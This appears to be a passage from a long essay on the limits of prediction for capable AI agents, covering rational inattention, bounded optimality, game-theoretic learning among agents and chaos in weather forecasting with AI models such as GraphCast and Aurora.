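The fraction of the error that remains depends only on the ratio of capacity to the number of quantities. With 20 bits for 10 quantities, the agent has 2 bits for each, and a sixteenth of the original squared error remains. The same fraction remains with 20,000 bits for 10,000 quantities. If capacity grew a thousandfold while the number of quantities stayed at 10, each quantity would get 2,000 bits and the errors would be far too small to measure. If capacity grew a thousandfold and the number of quantities grew ten-thousandfold, to 100,000, each would get a fifth of a bit, and about three quarters of the error would remain.

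If an agent's total attention and the number of matters it handles both grow a thousandfold, the error on each matter stays the same size, but there are a thousand times as many errors. If each error has the same small chance of causing an accident, the larger agent will cause more accidents in total, even though it knows as much about each matter as the smaller one did.

An agent with a larger load also needs more capacity before it attends to minor matters. If one quantity has the same variance as the others but a hundredth of their importance, the agent will ignore it until each of the others has about 3.3 bits. That takes 33 bits when there are 10 others and about 33,000 when there are 10,000. An agent with a thousand times the capacity and a thousand times the load will therefore still ignore any matter that was too small for the original agent.

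The load grows especially fast if an agent has to track how other agents affect each other, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs. If each pair takes the same amount of attention, an agent with a thousand times the capacity needed to track those pairs could track every pair among about 31,600 agents, only about 32 times as many. If it had to track every group of three, the same increase in capacity would cover only about ten times as many agents.

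Few real tasks require an agent to know everything about its surroundings. A driver needs to watch the nearby cars, but doesn't need to know how two cars in another city affect each other. Often a total or an average is enough, and estimating it can take far less information. Suppose an agent has 10 bits and there are 1,000 independent quantities, each with a variance of 1. If it needs to know every quantity, each gets a hundredth of a bit and nearly 99% of the squared error remains. If it needs only their sum, it can use all 10 bits on that one number, and the squared error in the sum falls from 1,000 to about 0.001. Fulton notes that such an agent arranges its uncertainty so that its errors about the separate quantities tend to cancel out.

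This saving depends on getting the sum directly. The theory assumes that information comes in whatever form the agent wants, as it does when a shopper looks up a price index. If nobody has published the sum, the agent may have to read all 1,000 numbers to calculate it, just as the agent with the unseen lamp had to watch all 90 switches.

The ratio also matters less if an agent can buy capacity when it needs it. Sims's 2003 model set a strict limit on capacity, but Maćkowiak and colleagues report that most later work assumes a price per bit instead. When capacity is fixed and one quantity becomes more important, the agent attends to it more and knows less about the others. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a study of financial contagion in which trouble spreads between markets because investors shift their attention from a healthy market to a distressed one. With a constant price per bit, the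 agent buys more capacity for the quantity that has become important and takes none from the others. Doubling the number of quantities then doubles the agent's total cost but leaves the error in each unchanged.

An AI agent that can rent more computers is closer to the second case over a month, but closer to the first over a single second. Flight 401's crew could not have brought in another pilot in the last two minutes of the flight. A program can start another copy of itself much faster than that if it has detected that it needs one.

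### Deciding what to think about

Rational inattention penalizes an agent for the information it takes in, but not for the computation it does to get it. The amounts of information and computation can differ enormously, as in Savage's bet on a remote digit of π. Maćkowiak and colleagues mention a similar problem with experiments in which people judge numbers of balls. Telling 49 from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, although either answer can resolve the same amount of uncertainty.

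The theory also leaves out the time it takes to decide how to divide attention. The agent in the building had to solve a small optimisation problem before it looked at any room. The problem would be much larger with a million quantities, and the agent might do better to settle for a rough answer. But it would take time to decide how rough, and more time to decide how long to spend on that decision. Each decision about thinking seems to need another one before it, with no obvious end.

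In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian describe how this difficulty arises. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the best expected result, but computing takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A program that works out the best chess move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could instead choose the best calculation to do in the time available, but that choice is itself a calculation, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often harder than the original problem.

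Bounded optimality judges an agent's whole program instead of its separate decisions. V(l, M, E) is the average score that a program l achieves when it runs on a machine M in a set of environments E, each weighted by its probability. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that M can run has a higher average score than the agent's own. This definition accounts for the time spent deciding what to think about, because a program that takes too long to decide acts late and scores badly. A simple rule of thumb can be optimal if anything more careful would take too long. The agent doesn't have to justify its rule each time it uses it, which stops the regress of deciding how to decide.

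Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that sorts letters. It has several procedures for reading an address, and the slower ones are more accurate. It must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. If the next arrival time is known, the best program is the most accurate procedure that will finish in time. If the time is uncertain, running several procedures in turn can be better, because the machine then has some answer ready when the next letter comes.

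In one example, the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Running the procedures from fastest to slowest earns 0.25 on average. The most accurate procedure alone earns 0.21, because it finishes before the next letter arrives only 30% of the time.

The usual reply to the regress is that something chooses the rule in advance, whether a designer, as with the letter sorter, or evolution or practice. Such a rule could plausibly allocate attention accurately in repeated decisions. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of a manager who inspects hundreds of job applications a day and has learned which parts to read. A driver likewise knows where to look for road signs, but Maćkowiak and colleagues doubt that the driver will pick out exactly the right information when the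 car in front has a puncture and spins out of control. The reply is therefore weakest in new situations, where catastrophic accidents may be more likely.

Under bounded optimality, if a larger machine can run every program that a smaller one can, at least as fast, then its best program must do at least as well in the same environments. But the definition gives no way to find that program, and a computer with just 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs. The best program is also best only on average, for the environments and probabilities the designer had in mind, so it may do terribly in an environment the designer thought almost impossible.

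An agent with more capacity does not necessarily use a smaller share of it to choose what to attend to. For example, an agent might receive a million reports a day and have two million units of processing capacity. If a glance at a report takes 1 unit and a full reading takes 1,000, glancing at every report uses half the agent's capacity and leaves enough to read 1,000 reports in full. If its capacity and the number of reports both grow a thousandfold, the glances still use half. The agent could avoid glancing at every report by applying a fixed rule, such as reading only reports from certain senders, but it would then miss any important reports that the rule excludes.

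### The model's assumptions

The building example assumed that the temperatures were independent. Real quantities are often related, and an agent that knows how they are related can learn about several from a single observation. Suppose two quantities each have a variance of 1. One bit of attention reduces their total squared error from 2 to 1 if they are independent, but to about 0.58 if they have a correlation of 0.9 and the bit is devoted to their average. In this respect, assuming independence understates what a large agent could do, because it could discover and use far more such relationships than a small one.

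Relationships between quantities can make preparing for rare events easier too. In an earlier version of the work on rare events, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt found that agents are unprepared when the right action in the rare event is uncorrelated with the right action in normal times. If the two actions are similar, everyday practice also prepares the agent for the crisis. But assuming that quantities are independent also rules out harm that comes only from a combination, such as two chemicals that are safe to store separately but explosive together. An agent that must check combinations has to track many more things than the items on its list, so in this case the assumption makes a large agent's task look too easy.

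The agent also knew exactly how much each temperature varied. Suppose it believes that the cellar's variance is 1, but a faulty heater has raised it to 100. The agent uses all 3 bits on the other two rooms and gets squared errors of 1 in the boiler room, 1 in the office and 100 in the cellar. If it had known the true variances, it could have had errors of 5, 4 and 5. Maćkowiak and colleagues warn that wrong beliefs can do extra damage in this theory, because they affect what the agent looks at as well as what it concludes. An agent that never checks the cellar will also get no evidence that its belief about the cellar is wrong.

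A large agent can protect itself against such mistakes more easily than a small one, because it can spare attention for occasional random checks and has more data from which to estimate the variances. But estimates from past data are unreliable if the variances keep changing, and a powerful agent may change them by its own actions. Assuming known variances therefore overstates a large agent's performance most when it is doing something new.

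The theory assumes that the agent's list of things to track is complete, and this assumption helps a large agent most. As capacity rises, the agent eventually attends to every item on the list that it gives some importance, but it never attends to an item that isn't listed. For example, if a gas pipe runs under the building and the agent has never considered gas, more capacity will only give it better temperature readings. This omission differs from giving the cellar no importance, because the agent might care a great deal about gas if it thought of it. More computing could help it think of gas, but the model doesn't include that activity, so it can't be used to estimate how much capacity it would take.

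Processing more information may not help the agent learn about a danger, even one on the list. Sims distinguishes freely available information from information that has to be produced by costly investigation. If a new drug has an even chance of being better than the existing one, a clinical trial that settles the question yields one bit of information. An agent that could process a trillion bits a second would still have to wait for the trial's results.

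## Theorems and simulations of agents predicting one another

In the theory of rational inattention, the things an agent watches don't react to its forecasts. A storm, for example, follows the same path however well people predict it. But other agents may change what they do once they work out what someone expects of them. The box with two lights did this in the simplest possible way, but a predictor could get around this by keeping its forecast secret. An agent with rivals can rarely keep its forecasts secret, because it acts on them, and rivals who see its actions can often infer what it expected.

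### Matching pennies with unknown prizes

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) proves that in some games perfectly rational players can't all learn to predict one another, whatever learning method they use. Its example is matching pennies, in which two players, A and B, each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ.

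If the loser always pays the winner a dollar, the game has one Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal odds. Neither knows which side the other will show, but each can correctly predict the odds, which is all that Foster and Young require.

The game can be played for snacks instead of a dollar. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If only A shows heads, A buys B a coke, and if only B does, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack. They play once a day, and for ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, so A expects tails next. A wants to match, so A will certainly play tails. But if B is also a good predictor, B expects this and plays heads,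 which makes A's forecast wrong. Whenever both players are certain to make a particular move, one of them would have done better with the other move, so that player must have made a bad forecast.

Both players can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random, and a perfectly rational player does that only when the two moves seem exactly equally good. Suppose B values a bag of chips at 1.1 and a coke at 1, and counts buying A a snack as a loss of 1. B is then indifferent only if B thinks A will show heads with probability exactly 21/41, or about 51.2%. If B's forecast is even slightly higher, B plays tails for certain. B's forecast depends on B's initial beliefs and the history of play. Ten days of play have 4¹⁰ possible histories, so B has at most about a million possible forecasts for the eleventh day. Because B's tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the probability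 that one of these forecasts makes B exactly indifferent is zero. The same argument applies on every later day.

Foster and Young credit this argument to the economist James Jordan, whose version covers only players who ignore the future, while their own theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It assumes two players with almost exactly opposed interests, in a game where every equilibrium requires them to randomise over all their moves. Before play begins, the payoffs change by small random amounts and then stay fixed, and each player sees only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's moves. For almost every set of payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

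The theorem puts no limit on the players' memory or computing power, so it would apply to superhuman AI agents that met its conditions. Limited attention doesn't cause the result, since each player has only one rival to watch and sees every move.

But the players don't need good forecasts to avoid heavy losses. In the dollar game, a player who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average whatever the rival does, and with slightly altered payoffs the same tactic loses very little. The proof also assumes that players always take the better option, however small its advantage, so it doesn't cover a player who is willing to toss a coin when two moves are almost equally good. Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer may still find regularities. If each player responds to how often the rival has shown heads so far, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, even though the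 players don't learn to predict each other's next move.

AI agents might avoid some of the theorem's conditions. Programs can show each other their source code, which could reveal far more than their moves do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites a long line of work on agents that cooperate because they can read each other's code. This helps most when both sides gain from being predictable. Neither player gains from it in matching pennies, so each has good reason to hide its code or include a random choice in it. A binding agreement can also remove the need for prediction. For example, A and B could agree to take turns buying the snacks, if that suited them both. But no agreement can make both sides better off when one's gain is exactly the other's loss.

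### The grain of truth

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a seemingly contrary result. Players learn to predict one another if each player's initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. This condition, which they called a *grain of truth*, is the realizability condition applied to strategies.

Reasonable beliefs often lack a "grain of truth", meaning that they give no probability to the other agent's actual strategy. Suppose A and B each believe that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Each agent's best reply is then almost always to play heads or tails with certainty, so neither is doing what the other believes.

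*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why players who try to fix this by adding the missing strategy to their lists of possibilities may have to keep adding strategies forever. Once A has added B's strategy, A's best strategy may change to one that B hasn't considered. If B adds that one, B's best strategy may change too, to one that isn't on A's list.

Some short lists avoid the problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Every strategy on the list cooperates until a set round, or until the other player betrays it, and betrays from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also on the list. This is no longer true if the list includes "tit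 for tat", which copies the other player's last move.

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a very large list of strategies that includes every strategy a computer program could follow, as well as the best replies their agents need. Suppose a program queries such an oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, and then produces the other one. The oracle returns a random answer, so each output has a probability of one half, which is also the correct forecast. This resolves the case of the box with two lights, provided that a forecast can be a probability.

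A grain of truth may still not be enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play matching pennies badly forever. One always shows heads. The other wins when the pennies match, so it would win every time by always showing heads, but it repeats heads, heads, tails and wins only two thirds of the time. Each agent keeps to its routine because it began with a strong belief that any change would probably mean no reward ever again. Neither tests that belief, just as the agent in the building never checked the cellar.

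Their solution is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring the more likely ones, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike's group proved that agents using this method approach a Nash equilibrium in any game that a program can run. But the guarantee compares each agent with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent that has ruined itself by exploring can meet this standard, so the theorem doesn't rule out irreversible accidents.

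Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original case, in which Bayesian players know the game and play it repeatedly forever. They also explain why this doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem. That theorem lets payoffs vary by any real number, so players are almost never exactly indifferent between moves. Wyeth and colleagues don't allow such changes, and their oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equally good.

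Perfectly rational agents can predict one another in principle, if they all rely on the same reflective oracle. A program can only approximate such an oracle. Its answers get closer to the right ones the longer it runs, but nobody can tell in general when they are close enough. An agent with a deadline can therefore improve its forecasts of other agents with more computing power, but it generally can't tell how good they have become. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical".

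The similarity of AI agents to one another may help more in practice. Many of them may run on copies of the same model, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows how an agent can use what it knows about itself to predict others like it. This could greatly reduce its tracking load, because a description of a thousand copies of one program is hardly longer than a description of one. The agent would still need to know what each copy had seen, which it can't learn from further rounds of "I think that you think" because they add computation but no new observations.

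### Learning in random games

The theorems don't show how often agents will have trouble predicting each other in practice. Galla and Farmer (2011) approached this question in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* by simulating games with random payoffs. Two players, Alice and Bob, each had 50 possible moves. The payoff tables stayed the same throughout a game, so the players had nothing to adapt to except each other. A parameter, Γ, set how far their interests conflicted. At Γ = −1 the game was zero-sum, so whatever Alice won, Bob lost, and at Γ = 0 their payoffs were unrelated.

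Alice and Bob learned by a version of a rule that economists have found to describe fairly well how people learn in games. Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it at each step:

New score = (1 − α) × old score + average payoff of the move against the rival's current strategy

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). The number α measures memory loss, from 0 (the player never forgets) to 1 (the player remembers only the latest step). When β, the *intensity of choice*, is zero, the player uses all moves equally often. At high values of β, it strongly favours the moves with the best scores.

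When the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short, both players tended to settle on fixed strategies. With unrelated payoffs and long memories, their strategies tended to cycle or change chaotically. In the most complex cases, a player would almost never use a particular move for a long time, with the probability of using it as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly favour it. Estimates of α and β from experiments with people suggest that human learners may be in or near the chaotic region, although those experiments used games with only a few moves.

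A cleverer learner could cope with some of this. If play follows a cycle or a simple chaotic pattern, the learner can search the record for a moment that resembles the present and see what happened next. This method fails when the chaos is *high-dimensional*, meaning roughly that describing the current state of play takes many independent numbers. If the learner divides each number's range into ten parts, three numbers have 1,000 combinations, and a fairly short record could include most of them. Twenty numbers have 10²⁰ combinations, and collecting that many observations at a million a second would take about three million years. Processing the record faster wouldn't help, because the record would still be too short.

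Galla and Farmer therefore suspect that some games are unlearnable, whatever method the players use. There may be a way around this, because all the complexity in their simulations comes from a short learning rule and 5,000 payoffs. An observer who guessed the rule could try to estimate the payoffs instead of waiting for past play to repeat itself. Chaos would still limit how far ahead the observer could predict, as it does with the weather.

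Alice and Bob are also very simple learners, and neither tries to work out how the other learns. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found cycles and simple forms of chaos even in games where each player has two moves, and they accept that a smarter player might guess the pattern and exploit it. An AI agent far ahead of its rivals could perhaps do this routinely. But they doubt that the forecaster would always win, because forecasting takes resources, and two or more forecasters who respond to each other can easily make play complicated again. Leike and colleagues similarly remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. One agent can be in that position, but not all of them at once, so an agent's success here depends on its lead over the others, as with the two shops' pricing programs.

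*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a related weakness in standard reinforcement learning, the usual way of turning language models into agents, although language models don't learn by Alice and Bob's rule. Standard reinforcement learning improves an agent's behaviour using past data, as if its surroundings stayed the same. When the surroundings include other agents that are also learning, the data is out of date by the time the agent uses it.

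Pangallo and colleagues also identified which small games cause trouble. The best replies must go round in a circle, and the players must adapt quickly. In matching pennies, for example, A switches to match, B then switches to differ, and A switches again. When each player has two moves, the payoffs they compare can be ordered in 16 ways, and only two of these create a circle. That would be one game in eight if the payoffs were random and independent. In the other games, quick learners soon settle on a predictable pair of moves, as drivers do when they all keep to the same side of the road.

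### Whether a longer memory helps

Computing power can give an agent a longer memory, so Galla and Farmer's results suggest that more computing power could make play less stable. Part of the reason is that their rule adds up past payoffs, so a longer memory widens the gaps between moves' scores and makes the player much more sensitive to small advantages. For example, a player might have β = 0.01 and a move that earns 0.1 more than another at every step. If α is 0.001, the better move's score ends up 100 points higher, and the player uses it about 2.7 times as often as the other. If α is 0.0001, which gives the player a longer memory, the better move's score ends up 1,000 points higher, and the player uses it about 22,000 times as often.

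Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, used a rule that averages past payoffs instead of adding them up. Under that rule, a move that pays 0.1 more on average scores 0.1 higher in the long run, however long the memory. They found that a long memory helped agents settle, while agents that reacted mainly to recent results fell into cycles or chaos. So the instability in Galla and Farmer's games probably comes from responding too sharply to small differences, and an agent with a huge memory could avoid it by responding more gently. But that would mean giving up some immediate advantage, and a rival might not do the same.

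### Adding more players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to any number of players, p. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, play can settle only when:

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

Here e is about 2.718. The ratio α/β must exceed 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for 10 players and 16.5 for 101, so players in a larger group must forget faster or respond less sharply for their behaviour to settle down. In a zero-sum game, two players with any memory loss at all will settle, but three or more may not. For any fixed memory and intensity of choice, play among players with conflicting interests becomes unstable when there are enough of them.

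This conclusion depends mostly on an approximate calculation for games with infinitely many moves. Sanders and colleagues could simulate at most five players, and with five they could allow only four moves each. The calculation matched the simulations well for two players with 50 moves, and less well for five players with four moves.

The difficulty of random games is a good example of a load that exceeds capacity. In a game with 10 players and 10 possible moves each, every player's payoff depends on what all 10 do, so the full table of payoffs has 10¹¹ entries. A computer with a thousand times the memory needed for that table couldn't quite hold the table for 13 players. Real situations are rarely this hard, because they usually have structure that an agent can use to simplify them, and random games have none.

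### Settling for good enough

Agents that can't find the best strategy may still do fairly well. Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied a game in which each agent repeatedly chooses between two options, such as buying and selling. A fixed random number determines how each agent's choice affects each of the others. When this effect is the same in both directions for every pair of agents, agents with long memories settle into an arrangement whose average reward is about 8% below the best possible. Most of the arrangements they could have become stuck in are about 33% below it.

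The agents could do better only with a central planner that knew every interaction and had enormous computing power, because the time needed to find the best arrangement grows exponentially with the number of agents. Many of the simulations had 256 agents, which allows about 10⁷⁷ combinations of choices. Garnier-Brun and colleagues call such situations unlearnable and see the result as an example of Simon's satisficing. An 8% shortfall is modest when the best arrangement is almost impossible to find. The shortfall is larger when the agents' effects on one another aren't mutual, because play can then become chaotic and average rewards fall.

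Even the good arrangements are hard to predict. If a large group restarts the same game from a different position, which agents do well is almost unrelated to which did well before. If the agents' choices also include a little randomness, the group can keep nearly the same arrangement for a very long time and then move to a completely different one. These stable periods get longer as the game goes on. An agent that had watched one might reasonably conclude that it could attend to something else, but that conclusion could become wrong without any change outside the group.

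## Forecasting experiments on chaotic systems

Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to forecast even though they don't respond to forecasts. A very capable agent would have better data and faster computers than today's forecasters. How much further ahead it could forecast depends on how the small errors in its data grow.

### The predictability horizon

In the simplest kind of chaos, an error grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If the starting error is ε₀ and the growth rate is λ, the error after time t is ε₀ × e^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when this reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for t gives the predictability horizon:

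T = ln(Δ / ε₀) / λ

Suppose an error doubles every day (λ ≈ 0.69 per day) and the forecaster can tolerate an error a thousand times larger than the starting one. The forecast horizon is then about 10 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend it to 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate to 30. Heninger and Johnson describe this as a logarithmic return on better measurement in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*.

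More computing power can reduce the starting error by extracting more information from the same observations, and it can make the calculation more exact. It can't change λ, which is a property of the system.

Weather forecasts have nevertheless improved a lot. According to *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a research summary by the American Economic Association, five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. If errors double every day, gaining those four days through better data alone would have required starting errors 16 times smaller. Better forecasting models probably account for part of the improvement.

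Heninger works through a simpler case for the research group AI Impacts. A ball bounces between three round disks arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps L between them are 5 cm. Two balls traveling on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart strike the same disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R, or 5d, apart.

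The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, after 12 bounces it is at least 5¹² times larger, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the middle while the other missed it completely. A measurement a thousand times finer would extend the forecast by only about four bounces, because four bounces multiply the error by at least 5⁴, or 625.

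For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle allows far greater precision than the width of an atom, which Heninger treats as a limit set by quantum mechanics. But by a rough calculation, even a forecaster who reached the true quantum limit could not predict the ball's path beyond about 22 bounces.

### The butterfly effect

Under the formula, a forecaster who can keep improving their measurements can predict as far ahead as they like. But many meteorologists think atmospheric forecasts have a fixed limit that no improvement in measurement can overcome, because small-scale errors grow and spread to larger scales too quickly. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) uses "butterfly effect" for this stronger claim.

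In 1969, the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz concluded from a simplified model of turbulence that more detailed measurements can extend a weather forecast only up to a finite limit. Errors in the position of a thundercloud grow much faster than errors in the position of a weather front. A forecaster who starts to measure individual clouds therefore gains only the time that cloud-sized errors take to spread to larger scales, and measuring smaller eddies gains even less. If the first improvement adds 4 days to the forecast, the next adds 2, the next adds 1, and so on, the total gain will never exceed 8 days.

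Later researchers described the process in three stages, which Selz and Craig summarise. Tiny errors first grow in areas of storms and heavy rain, and within 6 to 12 hours the pattern of clouds in the forecast is unrelated to the real one. Atmospheric waves and air flowing out of the storms then carry the errors over wider areas. Finally the errors grow to affect large weather systems and, after about two weeks, even the largest patterns on the planet.

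The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's model. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. The paper also reports that Lorenz's model left out processes that affect the real limit, as Lorenz later acknowledged. More realistic simulations have put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

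Today's forecasts have not yet reached this limit. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect dominates only when starting errors fall to about 10% of their current size. Until then, better measurements should keep extending the forecast range at the ordinary logarithmic rate.

### Forecasting a month ahead in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather to make forecasts. Its forecasts usually start from ERA5, a reconstruction of the atmosphere from observations. Vonich and Hakim asked whether a slightly different starting point would have given a much better forecast.

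The researchers ran a forecast from ERA5 and compared it with the weather that followed. They calculated how each number in the starting data had contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it, and ran the forecast again. They first fitted two days of weather, then extended the period three days at a time until it reached 14 days. They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For 61 of the dates they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days, because longer forecasts depended on finer adjustments than ordinary precision could record.

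After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91% across the dates tested. In the 61 longer cases, the forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and were still detectably better than the unadjusted ones at 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the errors that such reconstructions normally contain. GraphCast's grid was too coarse to show individual storms, so the result applies only to large weather systems.

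No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting point required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and describe their result as proof that such starting points exist. They also tested a version with most of the hindsight removed, adding the average of all 732 adjustments to every starting point. This reduced the error over 30 days by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all of the benefit came from adjustments specific to each date.

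The adjustments may have brought the starting data closer to the true state of the atmosphere, or they may have compensated for mistakes in GraphCast. The second possibility is more likely than it sounds, because in a chaotic system a tiny change to the starting data can have a large effect later, and a method with access to the correct outcome can use this to steer the model towards it. The method's freedom to do this was limited, though, because it could adjust only 1.6% as many numbers as it had to match in the longest forecasts.

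Vonich and Hakim tested whether the adjustments had corrected the data by giving the adjusted starting points to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. If the data were all that had been corrected, both models should have benefited about equally. After four days, GraphCast's error was 62% lower and Pangu-Weather's was 21% lower, which was Pangu-Weather's largest improvement. Some of its forecasts got worse. The comparison is a little unfair to Pangu-Weather, which starts from one snapshot of the atmosphere instead of GraphCast's two and needed the data converted to a finer grid. Vonich and Hakim still conclude that the adjustments corrected errors in both the data and GraphCast. Their earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, so the larger sample weakened their case that the gains came from correcting the data.

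### Whether AI models contain the butterfly effect

Selz and Craig tested whether AI weather models reproduce the butterfly effect. They compared six of them, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with ICON, a conventional model that calculates the weather from physical equations. They ran each model from five slightly different starting states for 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America. They reduced the differences between the states to a thousandth of the usual uncertainty and tracked how those differences grew.

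The researchers looked for six signs of the butterfly effect, such as very fast early growth in the differences between forecasts, growth concentrated where it was raining, and a limit on how far ahead the model could forecast. ICON showed all six. In its most detailed version, the energy of the wind differences grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, after which growth slowed to a doubling time of about a day.

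No AI model showed all six signs in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and the much larger Aurora had no burst of early growth. GraphCast and some others did, but the differences were spread fairly evenly over the map instead of being concentrated where it rained. Selz and Craig traced these differences to rounding errors. Two of the models had no early growth when they ran on a CPU instead of a GPU.

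In a further test, Selz and Craig varied the size of the starting differences and ran the models for 45 days. ICON's horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days however small the differences became. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no limit, as if good enough data could extend a forecast indefinitely. GraphCast's horizon levelled off at about 15 days, but only because of rounding errors.

Pangu-Weather and Aurora would give nearly the same forecast for two almost identical states whether or not the real atmosphere has a butterfly effect, so their results don't show that the atmosphere has no limit. These models learned from reconstructions of past weather whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test, so the training data contained no examples of what such tiny differences do. Training also rewarded most of the models for small average errors. When the true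 state could be any of many similar ones, a model does best on that measure by forecasting something close to their average. Even a perfectly trained model of this kind should therefore give nearly the same forecast for both states.

This weakens Vonich and Hakim's case but doesn't refute it, because they compared their forecasts with real weather and not just with another run of the same model. They argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting point could have matched the weather for a month. The disagreement is over whether their adjusted starting points were closer to the true state of the atmosphere. The average adjustment suggests they were, because it strengthened the tropical air circulation, which other researchers had found to be too weak in ERA5. But that average accounted for very little of the improvement. A stronger test would be to run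 the adjusted starting points in a conventional model, as Vonich and Hakim suggest, or to compare them with observations not used in ERA5.

Selz and Craig's evidence also has gaps, because ICON is itself a model and they tested only one starting date. The most detailed version of ICON needed too much computation for the 45-day runs, so the 12-to-13-day figure comes from coarser versions. It also depends on how much error a user will accept. Their view is still better supported for now, because ICON calculates the processes that drive early error growth and the AI models had no way to learn them.

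The two views have very different implications for how far ahead a superhuman forecaster could see, but computing power is not the main obstacle under either. Each of Vonich and Hakim's longest adjustments took about four hours on one graphics chip. A forecaster would lack the information needed to choose the right adjustment when making the forecast.

### Forecasts that run for years

An AI model can keep producing forecasts long after they have stopped being accurate. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years, feeding each forecast back in as the start of the next. Some broke down completely. An early version of FourCastNet produced runaway values after about eight days, and GraphCast did so after about nine months. Pangu-Weather's values stayed within bounds, but it lost the seasonal cycle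 and settled into a state that never changed.

Three models, including Aurora, kept producing realistic weather with realistic seasons even though they were no longer tracking the atmosphere. They had learned what weather usually looks like at each time of year, and they returned to that whatever their starting point. When Lehmann's group started Aurora from a picture of a cat, it soon produced plausible weather. When the group gave it the weather of 1 January but labelled the date 1 June, it switched to summer within days.

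This could mislead an agent that relied on such a model, because a forecast for day 300 looks almost as sharp and detailed as one for day 3, even though it no longer predicts the conditions on that day. The agent could find out how far ahead the model can predict by comparing old forecasts with what happened, but it would have to wait for the outcomes.

A long run may still provide useful statistics. Heninger and Johnson note that even when nobody can predict what a chaotic system will do on a given day, its averages and typical range are often predictable. The AI models only partly succeeded at predicting these statistics. In ten-year runs, Aurora's hottest days were not hot enough, and none of the three stable models consistently matched the real frequency of extreme temperatures.

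### Control in place of prediction

Heninger concludes that chaos limits how well anyone can play pinball. Commenters objected that the example shows a limit on prediction but is little evidence of a limit on skill. One said the best players can keep a ball in play for days, far beyond 12 bounces. Heninger had already conceded that they do this by keeping the ball on a few predictable ramps.

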